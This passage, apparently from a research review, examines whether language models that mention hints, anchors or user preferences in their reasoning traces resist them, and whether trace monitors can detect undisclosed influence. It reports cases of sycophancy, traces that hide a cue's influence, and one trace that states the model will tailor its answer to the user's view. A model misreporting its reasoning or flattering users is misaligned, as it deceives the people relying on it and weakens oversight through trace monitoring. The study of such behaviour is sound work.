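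A mention is also of little use for prediction when nearly every trace contains one. gpt-oss-120b followed the bare answer on 74% of these questions overall. When its trace mentions the suggestion, the estimated chance that it followed the answer rises only to between 76% and 79%. A trace that doesn't mention the suggestion is much more informative, but such traces are rare.

How the model handles the cue in its trace is more informative. Linzmayer and Elhadad had a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, read each trace without seeing the cue and rate how likely it was that something outside the medical evidence had steered the answer. When they compared a gpt-oss-120b trace that had followed a cue with one that had resisted, the one that had followed it scored higher 86% of the time. This rose to 92% when GPT-4.1 mini was given a description of typical warning signs, such as an argument that seems built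 to justify an answer, but that figure may be optimistic because the researchers wrote the description using the same data. For R1-14B's traces, the figures were only 64% and 66%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

The source of a cue also affects how much models follow it. On the full set of questions, GPT-5.4 moved towards the bare answer by 71 percentage points when the prompt attributed it to an authority such as a clinical guideline, by 53 when the prompt named no source, and by only 4 when it came from the patient. If a model writes "the guideline gives D", it may be giving a reason to choose D, whereas if it writes "the patient thinks it's D", it may be about to reject D. The relationship between mentioning a cue and following it therefore probably depends on how credible the cue seems.

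### Noticing a problem and finding the right answer

Sometimes a model recognizes that part of a prompt is wrong and still gets the question wrong. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested this by changing one detail in questions about news events, so that each contained a false premise. In one example, a news article had reported a think tank's estimate that the White House had begun or completed 53% of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative policy plan. The altered question attributed the estimate to a different organization. The answer options included 53% and "not enough information to answer."

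They gave 100 such questions to each of four chatbots with web search, all since overtaken by newer models. They counted a chatbot as noticing the falsehood if its reasoning explicitly flagged or corrected it, and as accurate if its final answer rejected the premise or gave the true facts.

| Chatbot | Noticed the false premise | Answered correctly | Noticed it but answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
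| Gemini 3 Pro | 80 | 55 | at least 25 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78 | 46 | at least 32 |
| Grok 4 | 59 | 70 | unknown |
| GPT-5 | 36 | 19 | at least 17 |

The last column is calculated from the other two. Claude noticed 78 false premises but gave only 46 correct answers in total, so it must have answered at least 32 of those 78 questions (41%) incorrectly. Grok answered at least 11 questions correctly without flagging the false premise.

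Suzgun and colleagues conclude that noticing a false premise and recovering the right answer are partly separate abilities. Grok often found the right facts by searching, whether or not it noticed the false premise. Claude sometimes failed to find the correct alternative, or flagged the false premise and then chose a wrong option. Some of those choices may be reasonable attempts to help. A chatbot that notices the mistaken attribution might still choose 53%, guessing that the user wants that figure.

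Noticing the cue may therefore help more on arithmetic problems, where a model that rejects the friend's answer of 69 can work out 71. But after rejecting a false claim about yesterday's news, a model still has to find out what happened. Accuracy alone is a poor measure of resistance because a wrong answer may come from a failed search rather than the false premise.

The results are also weak evidence on whether noticing a false premise predicts accuracy within one chatbot. Excluding Grok, the chatbots that noticed more false premises also answered more questions correctly, but this compares only three products, which have different search systems. Claude's published totals are compatible with 59% accuracy when it noticed the false premise and 0% when it didn't, but also with 31% when it noticed and 100% when it didn't. With 100 questions per chatbot, each published percentage is uncertain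 by up to 10 points in either direction.

A model can also reject a hint, work out the right answer and still give the hinted one. *Internal Reasoning vs. External Control* (2026) describes a model that was asked to count the integers whose square is less than 50. The answer is 15, but the user had suggested 7. In its trace, the model correctly listed the integers from −7 to 7 and called the hint incorrect, yet it gave 7 as its final answer. A single case can't show how common this is, but it does show that even rejection, the grade of acknowledgment closest to resistance, doesn't guarantee resistance.

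### Anchors that appear in the trace

Estimation questions leave more room for partial influence. Huang and colleagues built a set of 100 questions to measure anchoring. In 60, the model first judged whether a quantity was higher or lower than the anchor and then estimated it. In the other 40, the prompt contained an irrelevant number, such as a slot machine stopping on 114 before a question about a pelican's weight. The researchers ran each version 100 times and counted a question as anchored if the effect was statistically significant and above a minimum size.

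By this standard, anchoring affected 60.5% of the questions for the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and 27% for GPT-4o. The two reasoning models did slightly better, at 25% for DeepSeek-R1 and 22% for Qwen3-235B. The irrelevant numbers had less effect than the higher-or-lower comparisons. For DeepSeek-R1, the rates were 15% and 32%.

Huang and colleagues then had a judge model search DeepSeek-R1's traces for explicit mentions of the anchor. Mentions were less common on questions where the model was not anchored. The researchers suggest that reasoning about other information dilutes the anchor's influence. If so, a trace that focuses on the question itself would be a better sign of resistance than one that discusses the anchor.

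A simpler explanation is that a model with a good idea of a pelican's weight has no need to consider the slot machine and isn't swayed by it. The finding compares different questions, so it can't separate this explanation from any effect of mentioning the slot machine. Huang and colleagues ran each question repeatedly, so comparing runs of the same question with and without a mention could help separate the two.

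### Distractors in pictures

Studies of vision-language models, which answer questions about images, suggest that how much of a trace is about a cue may matter more than whether the trace mentions it. In *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* (2025), researchers added irrelevant objects to images and measured what share of the attributes described in each trace belonged to those objects instead of the one in the question. Accuracy was above 97% when distractors accounted for less than 20% of the attributes, but fell almost to zero when they accounted for more than half.

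A scorer who records only whether a trace mentions a distractor would count a brief remark that an object is irrelevant the same as a long description of it, although the two are associated with very different results. This could be one reason why studies that score mentions this way disagree.

The relationship might reflect the images, since more or larger distractors also led the models to describe more distractor attributes. But accuracy changed greatly when the researchers blocked the model from drawing on the words in its trace that described either the distractors or the target object, so the descriptions do seem to affect the answer.

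*Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) compares reasoning models with the base models they were built from. The reasoning models generally mentioned distractors more often, and more of their wrong answers included such a mention. When the models answered wrongly, they often treated the distractor as evidence. But because the reasoning models mention distractors more often overall, finding more mentions in their wrong answers doesn't show that a mention predicts an error.

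## Does getting a model to name the cue weaken its pull?

When a model mentions a cue unprompted, something else about the question may explain both the mention and the answer. Researchers can avoid this problem by making the model name the cue and checking whether it then follows the cue less often. They have tried this with one-line instructions, longer reasoning and retraining. Most of these interventions changed what models reported much more than they changed their answers, and one made models follow hints far more often.

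### What an intervention adds

In the earlier invented example with easy and hard questions, responses that mentioned the hint followed it more often only because most mentions came from hard questions. Suppose an instruction now makes the model mention the hint in all 200 responses. The model still follows it on 10% of the 100 easy questions and 50% of the 100 hard ones, or 30% overall, the same as before. The intervention correctly shows that mentioning the hint has no effect on following it, although the correlation suggested a large effect.

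This comparison works only if both prompts use the same questions or researchers randomly assign questions to prompts. It must also include every response to each prompt. If researchers drop the responses that don't follow the instruction, the original problem returns, because a model may fail to follow it more often on some kinds of question than on others.

An instruction to name the cue may also draw attention to it, or imply that it is suspicious or trustworthy. To isolate the effect of naming, researchers would need a second instruction of similar length unrelated to the cue.

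Getting a model to name the cue tests whether naming it changes the model's behavior, which is a separate question from whether naming it predicts that behavior. An unprompted mention could be predictive even if forcing one has no effect, just as a high thermometer reading indicates a fever even though warming the thermometer doesn't cause one.

### Repeating the numbers

The mildest intervention is to ask the model only to mention the cue. Kraishan took 30 short management scenarios from an existing benchmark, five for each of six biases. The anchoring scenarios came in three versions, one without an irrelevant number, one with it, and one that included it but told the model to restate every number in the prompt before answering. The seven models included Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, all well behind the models of late 2026. Each model answered every version ten times at each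 reasoning-length setting.

Without the extra instruction, the anchor shifted the average choice by 0.163 of the scale's length, or about 1.6 steps on an 11-point scale. Restating the numbers reduced the shift by about 9% (0.015 of the scale's length, or 0.15 of a step).

The reduction was small but fairly consistent. It appeared in five of the seven models and in all five scenarios, ranging from 0.004 to 0.036 across the scenarios. A test that treats each scenario as one observation gives p = .057, just above the usual .05 threshold for significance. A simpler test that counts only the direction of each change gives p = .063, the lowest value possible with five scenarios. The published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval from a reduction of 0.031 to an increase of 0.001. Restating may not help at all, and it probably removes no more than about a fifth of the anchoring in scenarios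 like these.

The instruction may have had little chance to affect the answer. A model may refer to the anchor in its trace without being told to, in which case restating it would add nothing. A reasoning model could also follow the instruction by listing the numbers in its visible reply, after it has settled on an answer in its trace. And because the instruction covers every number in the prompt, any benefit could come from the model reading the whole scenario more carefully rather than from naming the anchor.

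### Searching for hints

Mehta's instruction to look for hints required much more of models, which had to describe any hints they found and say whether they would follow or ignore them. One experiment compared all three of Mehta's instructions, with about 220 trials for each. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Instruction | Mentioned the hint | Followed it | Answered correctly | Chose another wrong option |
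|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think step by step | 51.4% | 29.5% | 43.6% | 26.8% |
| The same, with a monitoring notice | 45.9% | 35.0% | 44.1% | 20.9% |
| The same, with an order to look for hints | 86.4% | 53.2% | 27.7% | 19.1% |

Models followed the hint 24 percentage points more often when told to look for it. Correct answers fell by 16 points and other wrong answers by 8. With this many trials, the increase is very unlikely to be due to chance alone. The monitoring notice, which also serves as a rough check on the effect of adding any extra instruction, hardly changed accuracy.

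Mehta had expected that asking models to identify hints would help them resist, but now suggests that engaging with a hint makes it more salient. This is plausible, because closer attention to an irrelevant number increased its effect on people in one of Wilson and colleagues' experiments. But two weaknesses in Mehta's experiment make the explanation uncertain.

The three prompts didn't use matched questions, so the prompt that told the model to look for hints may have had harder ones. Mehta didn't record exactly how the questions were sampled, so harder questions could explain some of the difference. They would have to be a lot harder to explain all of it, since accuracy differed by only half a point between the other two prompts. We can't use the main experiment to check this, because its published counts combine all three prompts.

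The second weakness is the keyword search used to identify responses that mention the hint. Mehta ran the same instruction on 220 questions that contained no hint, and the search still flagged 150 responses (68.2%) as reporting one. In some of these, the model did wrongly report a hint. When asked for the largest mammal on Earth, for example, Claude Opus 4 listed how well known the answer "Blue Whale" was as a possible hint. But the keywords include "hint", so the search would also flag a response in which the model looked for hints and correctly said it found none.

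The keyword problem can't explain why models followed hints more often, because Mehta measured that from the option they chose. It does make it less clear that naming the hint was responsible. Suppose the keywords also turn up in 68.2% of responses that don't really report the hint. If p is the true share of responses that report it, then

0.864 = p + 0.682 × (1 − p),

which gives p = 0.57. That is only slightly above the 51.4% found with the plain prompt, which may itself include accidental matches. Real reports would then have barely increased while models followed hints nearly twice as often.

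Suppose instead that the whole 35-point rise in mentions was real, and that the instruction affected answers only through those extra mentions. The extra mentions would then have had to raise the chance of following the hint by 68 percentage points (23.7 ÷ 35.0). An effect that large is hard to believe, so the instruction probably also influenced answers in other ways.

Mehta's instruction may have made following a hint seem acceptable, since it presented following and ignoring as equal options. In one example, a tag marked Sydney as the confirmed capital of Australia. DeepSeek-R1 reported the tag and identified Canberra as the capital, but then answered Sydney, citing the "system verification". Mehta didn't test an instruction to report hints and then disregard them, which might have had a different effect.

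### Reasoning longer

A model that reasons for longer has more opportunity to name a cue and question it. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, using cues about a user's preferences. In one scenario, a county board is voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees, and the prompt reveals the user's politics. The cue appears either in the user's message or in material returned by a tool, such as a search of the user's email. It either states the preference or implies it.

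A response counted only if its answer took a side and the same model had not firmly taken one without the cue. A judge model saw only the trace and decided whether it contained a stated intention to tailor the answer. A separate pass used only the answer to determine whether it took the side the user preferred. Seeing the answer therefore couldn't influence how the judge read the trace.

The open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B has low, medium and high settings for reasoning effort. When the user stated a preference directly, the model followed it about equally often at all three settings. Among the answers that followed the preference, the share in which the model acknowledged the tailoring in its trace rose from 15% at low effort to 60% at medium and 82% at high.

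This is strong evidence that models can admit to being influenced much more often without resisting any better. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the extra reasoning. GPT-OSS-120B's traces were about six times as long at high effort as at medium, which gave the judge more text to find an admission in. In the same condition, the admission rate also rose from 0.77 to 0.93 for DeepSeek V4 Flash, but it changed little for the larger DeepSeek V4 Pro. Most models followed preferences about equally often at every effort setting.

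Kraishan also varied the amount of reasoning by requesting limits between 0 and 8,192 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from using no reasoning tokens to an average of 620, but irrelevant features of the prompt affected its answers about as much as before. Other models provided a weaker test, because GPT-5.1 averaged between 116 and 118 tokens at all three limits above zero, and DeepSeek-R1 often exceeded the lowest of these. When measured by the tokens the models actually used, more reasoning had no reliable effect on anchoring.

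Gema and colleagues also tested a system prompt that told models to attribute each relevant piece of information to its source and explain how it had shaped the answer. They measured the share of all cued answers that followed the preference without acknowledging this in the trace. For cues in the user's message, this share rose in the three Qwen 3.5 models and GPT-OSS-20B, the opposite of the intended effect. For cues returned by a tool, it fell by 4.5 percentage points in GLM 5.2. Because the measure combines following and reporting, a fall could mean that the model followed the preference less often or acknowledged doing so more often.

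### Being told to ignore the cue

An instruction to ignore a cue names the cue for the model and tells the model what to do about it. Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, tested such an instruction on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now well behind newer models. They used 12 questions from a prediction game, and each prompt included either a high or a low forecast attributed to an expert. They asked each question 30 times with each forecast, then repeated the experiment with an instruction to ignore the expert's answer.

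The instruction didn't reliably help. In a question about the temperature in Ottawa, the two forecasts were 16 degrees apart. GPT-4o's average answers were 15.3 degrees apart without the instruction and 15.6 with it. Dividing the gap between the answers by the gap between the forecasts gives a measure similar to the anchoring index. Averaged over the 12 questions, this ratio rose from 0.78 to 0.88 for GPT-4o and from 0.88 to 0.89 for GPT-4 when the instruction was added.

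These questions were a hard test for the instruction because the prompt still described the forecaster as an expert, and expert forecasts are normally worth using. The models also had little other information about the future events. The result is therefore weak evidence about how well the instruction works against obviously irrelevant numbers.

A much more recent paper, *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026), used a different kind of cue to test for hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an outcome as more predictable once it is known. Models read about 90 everyday situations and estimated the probability of particular outcomes. In one version, they weren't told what had happened. In two others, they were told the outcome and asked what they would have predicted from the situation alone. One of these two also explicitly instructed them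 to set the outcome aside.

Jhang confirmed a difference between the last two versions in only two of the six model configurations. The instruction to ignore the outcome lowered estimates by 3.93 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 0.85 points for Gemini 3.8 Flash at high effort. Both reductions were in the direction that would correct hindsight bias, but they were smaller than the 5 points Jhang had set in advance as the smallest difference worth caring about.

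With the instruction, Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash at both effort settings gave lower estimates than when they didn't know the outcome, so lower estimates were not necessarily better. Gemini at high effort was about 4 points lower. Without the instruction, its average would have been less than 1 point higher, still about 3 points too low. Knowing the outcome had not raised this model's estimates, and the instruction moved them slightly further from those it gave without knowing the outcome.

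The instruction probably didn't bring Sonnet's average closer to its original answer either. It lowered the average by 3.93 points, which would have helped only if the new average was less than 1.97 points (half the drop) below the original answer. Jhang's statistical bound puts it at least 1.84 points below, so the instruction helped only if the gap was between 1.84 and 1.97 points.

An average can hide improvements on individual questions, and the instruction may not have caused the low estimates. Jhang notes that the models may have seen these public questions in training, and that asking what one would have predicted differs from asking for a prediction. Still, comparing only the two versions that revealed the outcome would have made the instruction look modestly successful.

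### Training models to report cues

Researchers can train a model to acknowledge cues instead of asking it to in each prompt. Turpin and colleagues proposed one method, verbalization fine-tuning, in 2025. They started with traces in which a cue had influenced the answer but a monitor reading the trace had missed the influence. They had another model rewrite these traces to say explicitly that the answer relied on the cue, then trained the original model on the rewritten traces.

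A model trained only on admissions could learn to claim that every cue had influenced it. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, address this by also penalizing false claims of influence. Their method scores a trace by how well it helps another model predict behavior:

1. The trained model answers a question with a cue and again without it.
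2. A second model, the simulator, reads the cued question, the trace and the answer, and predicts what the first model answered without the cue.
3. If the prediction is right, the trace counts as faithful. If it is wrong, the model being trained rewrites its own trace until the simulator predicts correctly, with up to ten attempts.
4. Training makes faithful traces more likely and unfaithful ones less likely.

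For example, suppose a model answers B after a professor recommends B, but answers A without the recommendation. If the trace justifies B on the merits, the simulator predicts that the model would also answer B without the recommendation, so the trace counts as unfaithful. If the trace attributes the answer to the professor's opinion, the simulator can correctly predict A. But if the model would have answered B anyway, the same attribution would mislead the simulator and count as unfaithful.

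For each question with both kinds of trace, training minimizes

−R log P(faithful trace and its answer) − 0.4 R log[1 − P(unfaithful trace and its answer)],

where P is the probability that the model produces that response. The weight R depends on whether the trace helped or misled the simulator, compared with seeing the answer alone. The full formula also includes a small constant that keeps the second logarithm finite.

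The method greatly improved reporting. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, a monitor reading gpt-oss-120b's traces went from detecting 12% of the answers that a cue had changed to detecting 87% after training. It wrongly flagged fewer than 3% of the answers that the cue had not changed. Hase and Potts also scored both training methods by the geometric mean of the detection rate and the share of unchanged answers that the monitor correctly left unflagged. Their method raised this score by 27 points, compared with 5 for verbalization fine-tuning.

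The improvement didn't depend on longer traces. The average length fell from 137 words to 133 when the model rewrote its own traces, but rose to 187 in a version that used trial and error without rewriting. Raising gpt-oss-120b's reasoning effort left the monitor's score roughly flat. Gema and colleagues, by contrast, found a large rise in admissions, perhaps because they used different cues and didn't measure false admissions in the same way.

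Training improved the model's reporting of cues but did not obviously improve its resistance to them. Hase and Potts attribute the monitor's gains to changes in the traces, because a monitor that saw only the answers did about as well after training as before. Accuracy on the tasks usually changed by no more than 1 or 2 points. These results are indirect evidence about how often the model followed cues, but they fit the training design, which rewards accurate reports regardless of which evidence the model uses. When a cue has changed the answer, training on the rewritten traces teaches the model to follow the cue and acknowledge doing so.

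In one example, a user says they ate the donut their husband was saving for breakfast and asks whether this was wrong, adding that they think it wasn't. Before training, gpt-oss-120b called the act minor and agreed with the user. After training, its trace included the conclusion that eating the donut was wrong and a statement that it would adjust its response to match the user's view, and it gave the same answer as before.

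The comparison with verbalization fine-tuning also measures how well a monitor can detect a cue's influence, so it doesn't show whether that method changed how often models followed cues. Like the newer method, verbalization fine-tuning uses examples in which the model acknowledges relying on a cue. These examples don't train the model to stop relying on cues.

Training also didn't teach models to report every kind of influence. After counterfactual simulation training on cues against an option, such as a code comment marking it as incorrect, the monitor's score for Qwen3-235B rose only from 53% to 57%. For cues in favor of an option, it rose from 34% to 72%. The cues against an option changed nearly as many of the model's answers (18%) as the cues in favor (22%).

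### Why some interventions may work better than others

The interventions differ in what they require of a model once it has named the cue. A model can restate the numbers without deciding anything about them. Mehta's instruction requires a decision but allows either choice, and the two training methods reward the model for admitting that it followed the cue. Only the instructions to ignore a cue require the model to keep it from affecting the answer, and even they brought no clear improvement.

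The credibility of the cue may matter as much as the instruction. Kraishan's anchors were irrelevant by design, while many of Mehta's hints described the answer as confirmed by a system or a reliable person. If a model has reason to believe a source, drawing attention to the source may strengthen the case for following it. But the experiments also used different models, questions and measures, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the cue's credibility.

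Some interventions give the model other information to weigh against the cue. Lou and Sun included both the high and the low forecast in the prompt. On the eight questions where GPT-4's average answer without a forecast fell between the two, its average answer with both forecasts was close to the unanchored one. For Ottawa, it answered 68.5 degrees with both forecasts and 68 with neither. The two forecasts may simply have canceled each other out, since the method failed when both were on the same side of the unanchored answer.

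Jhang asked models for five weighted estimates instead of one. When the anchors were described as random numbers, this reduced a small Qwen3 model's anchoring index from about 0.95 to 0.34 but raised gpt-oss-120b's from 0.04 to 0.20. Considering more answers might reduce anchoring in strongly anchored models and increase it in models that already resist well, but two models aren't enough to establish this.

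Forewarning in people has a similar record, since even warnings that correctly described anchoring and its direction left much of the effect in place.

A better experiment would ask the same model the same questions several times, each with a different instruction: one unrelated to the cue, one to name it, one to judge its relevance, and one to ignore it. It would use obviously random cues and credible ones, and would also record the model's answers without any cue, to show whether each instruction returned the model to its original answer or made it overcorrect. Someone who already knows which part of a prompt is irrelevant can more simply delete it and ask again. Jhang points to work on self-blinding that distinguishes telling a model to ignore information from preventing it from seeing that information.

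## Do models overcorrect?

Models sometimes overcorrect. For example, an instruction not to favor the user made GPT-4.1 side against the user. But no known study has tested whether models overcorrect more often when they acknowledge a cue. Most hint experiments would miss nearly all overcorrection because all their hints point to wrong answers.

### What wrong hints hide

For each question, Young picked one of the three incorrect options at random and used it in all six hints. Because the hinted option was always wrong, a model that avoided it every time would never give up a right answer and would do very well on this test.

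Suppose three models each answer 70 of 100 such questions correctly without a hint. The first ignores hints, the second always gives the hinted answer, and the third never gives it. If the hint names the answer the third model would have given, that model picks one of the other three options at random.

| Model | Gives the hinted answer when the hint is wrong | Correct with wrong hints | Correct with right hints |
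|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores hints | 10 | 70 | 70 |
| Always follows them | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Always rejects them | 0 | about 73 | 0 |

The model that ignores hints still gives the hinted answer 10 times, because wrong hints match about a third of its 30 wrong answers by coincidence. The model that rejects hints changes those 10 answers, about 3 of them to the right one. It therefore looks slightly better than a truly resistant model when the hints are wrong, but it gets every question wrong when the hints are right.

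A milder tendency to reject hints would be even harder to notice. A model that rejected hints 20% of the time would gain less than a point when the hints were wrong, but would fall from 70 to 56 correct answers when they were right.

Some scoring schemes also don't distinguish overcorrecting for a cue from following it. *The Price of Agreement* (2026), which covers AI agents doing financial tasks, sorts responses by whether they acknowledge biased information and whether they are correct. A response that acknowledges the information and overcorrects therefore falls into the same category as one that acknowledges it and follows it. The paper considers this category nearly optimal because a reader can at least see the bias.

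Researchers can detect overcorrection by measuring how far a cue shifts the model's answer and whether the shift is toward or away from the cue, or by making some of the hints correct. Both designs require the model's answer without the cue, because a model that ignores a correct hint to a question it couldn't solve on its own has resisted the hint, not overcorrected.

### When the hint is right

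*Unspoken Hints* (Marioriyad, Adim and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2 Flash on math and logic problems with no hint, a right hint or a wrong one. Right hints raised average accuracy on all four sets of problems. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 18% to 48% when the prompt included a professor's correct answer. So neither model rejected all hints. They may still have abandoned some right answers, which the averages would not show.

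The same experiment suggests that some models mention a hint mainly when they disagree with it. When prompts for the AIME problems stated an answer outright, Gemini mentioned it in 3 of 124 responses when that answer was right and 19 of 71 when it was wrong. GPT-4o showed no such pattern. Gemini's figures are also uncertain because they include only responses in the required format, and only about a third of its responses to wrong hints used that format.

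*Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (Chang, 2026) tested whether making a model more skeptical also makes it reject good suggestions. Each of 500 arithmetic problems came with a wrong hint in one version and a right hint in another. When told to reason step by step, GPT-5.1 followed 11.4% of the wrong hints and accepted all the right ones.

Chang then added a judge model that checked, without knowing the correct answers, whether each final answer followed from the reasoning. If an answer failed the check, GPT-5.1 tried again with an instruction to be highly skeptical and ignore all hints from the user. It now followed none of the wrong hints, but it accepted only 88% of the right ones.

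A test with only wrong hints would have missed that 12% rejection rate. Most of these rejections probably weren't overcorrection, though. After rejecting a right hint, the model worked out the answer again. Chang reports that this mainly used more computation and did not reduce accuracy. Overall accuracy rose from 84.2% to 90.5%. Chang did not report whether the model had called the rejected hints suspicious in its reasoning.

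Models can also reject sound claims when there is no hint. Chang found that Claude 3.5 Haiku rejected 30 of 50 valid causal claims. In one example, the model denied that striking a match had caused the match to light, on the grounds that oxygen and other conditions were also necessary. Without a run that omits the hint, researchers could mistake this general reluctance to agree for distrust of the hint.

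A user's objection is another cue that may be right or wrong. In a separate test, Chang challenged models' answers whether or not they were correct, and asked the models to think again. GPT-5.2 abandoned 12.7% of its right answers and corrected 64.9% of its wrong ones. If *a* is the initial accuracy, *b* the share of right answers abandoned and *g* the share of wrong answers corrected, then

change in accuracy = (1 − *a*) × *g* − *a* × *b*.

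GPT-5.2 started with 87.8% accuracy, so it gained about 8 points from corrections and lost about 11 from giving in. It would have scored higher if it had ignored every objection. A model that started with lower accuracy could have benefited from the same rates of correction and giving in.

A study that reports only how often models give in will count stubbornness as a strength and miss the valid corrections a model failed to make. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) recommends reporting both how often models give in and how often they make valid corrections. It finds that suppressing either tendency also suppresses the other when models can't finish reasoning, but not when they have room to reason. A model that refuses a valid objection is still resisting, not overcorrecting, because it keeps its original answer.

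The same problem affects methods that change a model's internal activity. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) tried to reduce sycophancy (the tendency to side with the user) in Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024. Buchan measured how the model's internal activity differed, on average, when it disagreed rather than agreed, and added that difference to its activity while it was answering.

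On topics where the model had agreed with either of two opposing opinions, such as whether cats or dogs are better, agreement fell by 89%. But agreement with established facts, such as that the Earth is round, fell by 20%. The model already agreed with fewer than 6% of the corresponding false statements, so testing only false statements would have shown no harm.

### Instructions that reverse a bias

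The clearest example of overcorrection comes from *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026). Christian and Mazor wrote 60 disputes, such as one between roommates over cleaning, and included both sides in each prompt. One version of each prompt labeled the first party's account as the user's, and another labeled the second party's as the user's. An unbiased model would support the same party in both versions.

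The study measured support in logits, a scale on which each additional unit multiplies the odds of an answer by about 2.7. On average, GPT-4.1 supported a party by 9.34 logits more when that party was the user. When told not to be sycophantic or biased in the user's favor, it supported a party by 5.94 logits less when that party was the user. The instruction shifted its verdicts by about 15 logits, although a shift of 9.34 would have removed the bias. This fits the flexible correction model, in which the size of a correction depends on the believed bias rather than the actual one.

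Other instructions corrected too little. When Christian and Mazor asked GPT-4.1 to ignore which party was the user, or to imagine not knowing, it still favored the user by 2.5 to 6.6 logits. The much smaller Qwen2.5-7B favored the user by more than 11 logits under every instruction. Opposite biases can also cancel out in an average, and GPT-4.1 sided against the user in a minority of disputes even without an instruction.

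A second experiment had an uncued baseline, in which the models made decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, without information about race and gender. Adding this information changed GPT-4.1's answers by an average of 3.85 logits. Telling it not to discriminate increased the difference to 4.85, and asking what it would have decided without knowing the person's race and gender increased it to 9.24. Both prompts partly reduced the gaps between demographic groups, even though they moved individual decisions further from the baseline.

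In a scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 initially favored men by 0.67 logits. When asked what it would have decided without knowing the applicant's race and gender, it favored women by 1.95 logits. Christian and Mazor selected this example from 65 scenarios, so it doesn't show how common such reversals are.

The researchers measured the probabilities of one-word answers, so the models couldn't acknowledge a bias before answering. The instructions alone could produce overcorrection. Giving GPT-4.1 the verdict it had reached without knowing which party was the user worked better than any of the instructions. It adopted that verdict in 79% of cases, and its bias towards the user became much smaller but didn't disappear. Unlike an instruction, the verdict shows the model what it would have answered without the cue.

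Newer models may overcorrect too, since several gave estimates below their uncued ones in Jhang's hindsight experiment, but the cause is unknown.

### Biases that run backwards

Kraishan looked for reversals without instructing models to avoid bias. Positive scores in the table are shifts in the direction typical of people.

| Bias | Typical effect in people | Average score | 95% confidence interval |
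|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Estimates move towards a number seen beforehand | +0.163 | 0.111 to 0.215 |
| Framing | Describing outcomes as gains or losses changes how much risk people accept | −0.336 | −0.403 to −0.245 |
| Loss aversion | Losses count for more than equal gains | −0.586 | −0.914 to 0.031 |
| Confirmation bias | People favor evidence for what they already believe | −0.139 | −0.249 to −0.043 |
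| Escalation of commitment | People continue a failing course because they have invested in it | −0.070 | −0.119 to −0.031 |
| Availability | Events seem more likely if examples come to mind easily | −0.035 | −0.068 to 0.005 |

Only the results for anchoring and framing were significant after Kraishan corrected for testing six biases. Loss aversion had the largest average reversal, but the size varied greatly across its five scenarios. Still, all seven models had a positive average for anchoring and a negative one for framing, loss aversion, confirmation bias and escalation of commitment. This agreement would be surprising if the signs were random, although the models all answered the same few scenarios.

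A negative score doesn't show that a model noticed a bias and corrected too far. Kraishan suggests that training on human preferences may have taught models to give answers that seem rational. Expected-value reasoning could also explain the reversal for loss aversion. Many loss-averse people will refuse an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. The gamble is worth $50 on average, so a model that considers only the average will accept it, even without any awareness of loss aversion.

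The reversals also appeared without a reasoning trace. Averaged over all six biases, scores were negative for every model at every setting, including those with no reasoning tokens. The largest reversal for loss aversion, −0.87, came from Qwen3-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model. The reversals therefore can't be caused only by what happens in the trace.

Reasoning may add to them, however. With each doubling of reasoning tokens, scores became more negative by 0.006 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.010 for GPT-5.1. Going from no reasoning to the models' typical amounts would therefore lower the score by about 0.05 for Claude and 0.07 for GPT-5.1. The other two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, showed no reliable change.

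Claude's shifts stayed about the same size on average even as its score fell. This can happen if shifts in the human direction shrink about as much as shifts in the opposite direction grow. Overcorrecting during reasoning could produce this pattern, but so could reasoning more about expected value. Kraishan describes overcorrection as only one possible interpretation, and did not check, trial by trial, whether models acknowledged the cue when their answers reversed.

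Bose's results suggest that the direction of a framing effect can depend on a single sentence. In a well-known scenario about a disease outbreak, gpt-oss-120B showed almost no framing effect when the prompt presented the question as a routine task (0.02, compared with about 0.50 for people). The effect was 0.62 when the prompt described the task as a framing study, and it reversed to −0.32 when the prompt also described the model as skeptical and comfortable disagreeing with others. This was only one scenario, but it shows that the role a model is given can reverse its bias.

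### Rejecting an anchor and overshooting

In Bose's anchoring experiment, gpt-oss-120B ignored anchors on general-knowledge questions but nearly copied them on questions about invented quantities, where its median anchoring indexes ranged from 0.90 to 1.01. Bose did not test questions on which the model had the partial knowledge that people often have.

Some prompts told the model that it was taking part in a study of anchoring bias. This is much like forewarning, but it did not reduce anchoring on the invented quantities. When the prompt had no personality description, the index rose slightly, from 0.95 to 1.01.

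The medians do not reflect a small group of very different answers. On 3 to 4% of the questions about invented quantities, the model rejected an implausibly small anchor and gave an estimate many orders of magnitude larger. A few such answers can greatly change a mean. If 97 estimates are 10 and three are 1,000,000, the median is 10 but the mean is about 30,000. Bose therefore used the median and reported the extreme answers separately.

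These answers look like overcorrection, but an invented quantity has no true value to judge them against. A very small anchor may be implausible, so rejecting it may be reasonable. The model might also have given an enormous estimate without any anchor. Bose has released the data from these trials, so researchers could rerun the same questions without an anchor and see whether the model still gives extreme answers.

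### Noticing a bias and correcting too little

Models can also recognize a bias and correct too little. In *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models to answer survey questions as particular people would, and compared the models' answers with those of real respondents. The models tended to choose kinder or more socially approved answers than the respondents did.

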